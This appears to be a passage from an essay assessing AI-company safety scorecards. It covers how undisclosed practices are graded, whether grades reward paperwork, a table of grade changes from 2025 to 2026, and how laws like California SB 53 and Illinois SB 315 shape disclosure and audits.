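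Whether zero is fair also depends on what the grade is meant to measure. SaferAI rates public commitments, and an unpublished commitment can't reassure the public or bind the company. The institute's index also grades conduct, and a company may protect whistleblowers well without publishing a policy. Its reviewers disagreed about DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some found little to evaluate in governance, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation at these companies. All three received an F. Alibaba Cloud received a higher grade, a D-, even though reviewers cited a documented case of retaliation against an employee who reported a sexual assault.

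Companies can also avoid a bad grade if they are all silent about the same thing. The institute leaves out spending on security for model weights because companies rarely disclose it. This is understandable, since giving all nine companies a zero would not help anyone compare them, but it means that a serious weakness shared by the whole industry may not lower any company's grade.

A scorecard could print the average along with the number of indicators it covers, such as "3.0 on six of ten indicators", instead of choosing between zero and unknown for the rest. Readers could then distinguish Corvid from a company with the same average on all ten, and a buyer who cared about one of the unscored practices could ask Corvid about it directly.

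### Paperwork, candour and pressure to disclose

Critics can object that such grades reward companies for producing documents. Several of the institute's indicators measure whether a company has signed or submitted something. One is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, part of a campaign the institute itself organised, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. OpenAI made a similar complaint in its survey response. Asked which forms of retaliation its whistleblowing policy explicitly prohibits, it replied that a general ban already covers dismissal, demotion and pay cuts under established law, "notwithstanding the way this question is worded".

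Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks gives this objection some support, because it rose from a C+ to a B- even though the company had dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally if risks became too great. One reviewer said that dropping the promise had undermined frameworks across the industry. Reviewers credited Anthropic with the most detailed framework and with outside reviews of its risk reports. These are real advantages, but a more detailed framework can still commit a company to less.

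Signed commitments and written policies did not guarantee a good grade. Mistral signed the EU's Code of Practice and international safety commitments agreed in Seoul in 2024, but still came last. Reviewers considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that prevented criticism.

Supporters of these grades can reply that they give companies a reason to disclose more, because a poor grade attracts publicity. AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) opened by reporting that Anthropic had come first but that the industry as a whole was failing. If companies respond to such publicity, they should disclose more from one edition of the grades to the next.

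| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | -0.01 | Both times |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | -0.03 | Both times |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | -0.07 | Both times |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 | 2026 only |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | -0.24 | Both times |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | -0.11 | Neither time |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | -0.52 | 2025 only |
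| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | -0.55 | Neither time |

Meta is the clearest success. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute advised it to complete the survey and publish more about its models. Meta did both, and its grade for information sharing rose from a D- to a D+. Anthropic has also published the whistleblowing policy it had promised. But xAI stopped answering the survey, so the number of responses stayed at five even though the institute had added a ninth company.

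Not answering the second survey may have lowered xAI's grades, which fell most in information sharing and in governance, a domain that draws heavily on survey answers about whistleblowing. But DeepSeek's grades in those two domains fell by about as much, and it had not answered either survey. Z.ai answered both and also dropped to an F in governance. Two reviewers had left the panel and one had joined, and the institute had added indicators on safety incidents and military use. With eight companies and so many changes at once, the figures can't isolate the effect of answering the survey.

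New laws in California and the European Union also pushed companies to publish more during the same months, so the index doesn't account for all of the increase in openness. Its effect on conduct is even harder to see. Over the two years to mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development unilaterally, although three of them had been answering the survey.

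The evidence that candour lowers grades is also weak. Reviewers criticised OpenAI for admitting that outside tests finished after its staff had begun using the model widely, but the report still ranked it first for risk assessment. They praised Alibaba Cloud for disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. A company may have more to fear from the law than from a scorecard. Stelling and colleagues point out that the fines under California's SB 53 also cover a developer's violations of its own framework. A firm promise would raise the developer's SaferAI score but also make a violation easier to prove, so its lawyers may prefer wording such as "may consider".

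Graders may eventually be able to use outside audits to check some of the company claims that they now have to accept on trust. From January 2028, an Illinois law, SB 315, will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they have followed their frameworks. The developer must let the auditor see unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the law, and it can't make the auditor's payment depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.
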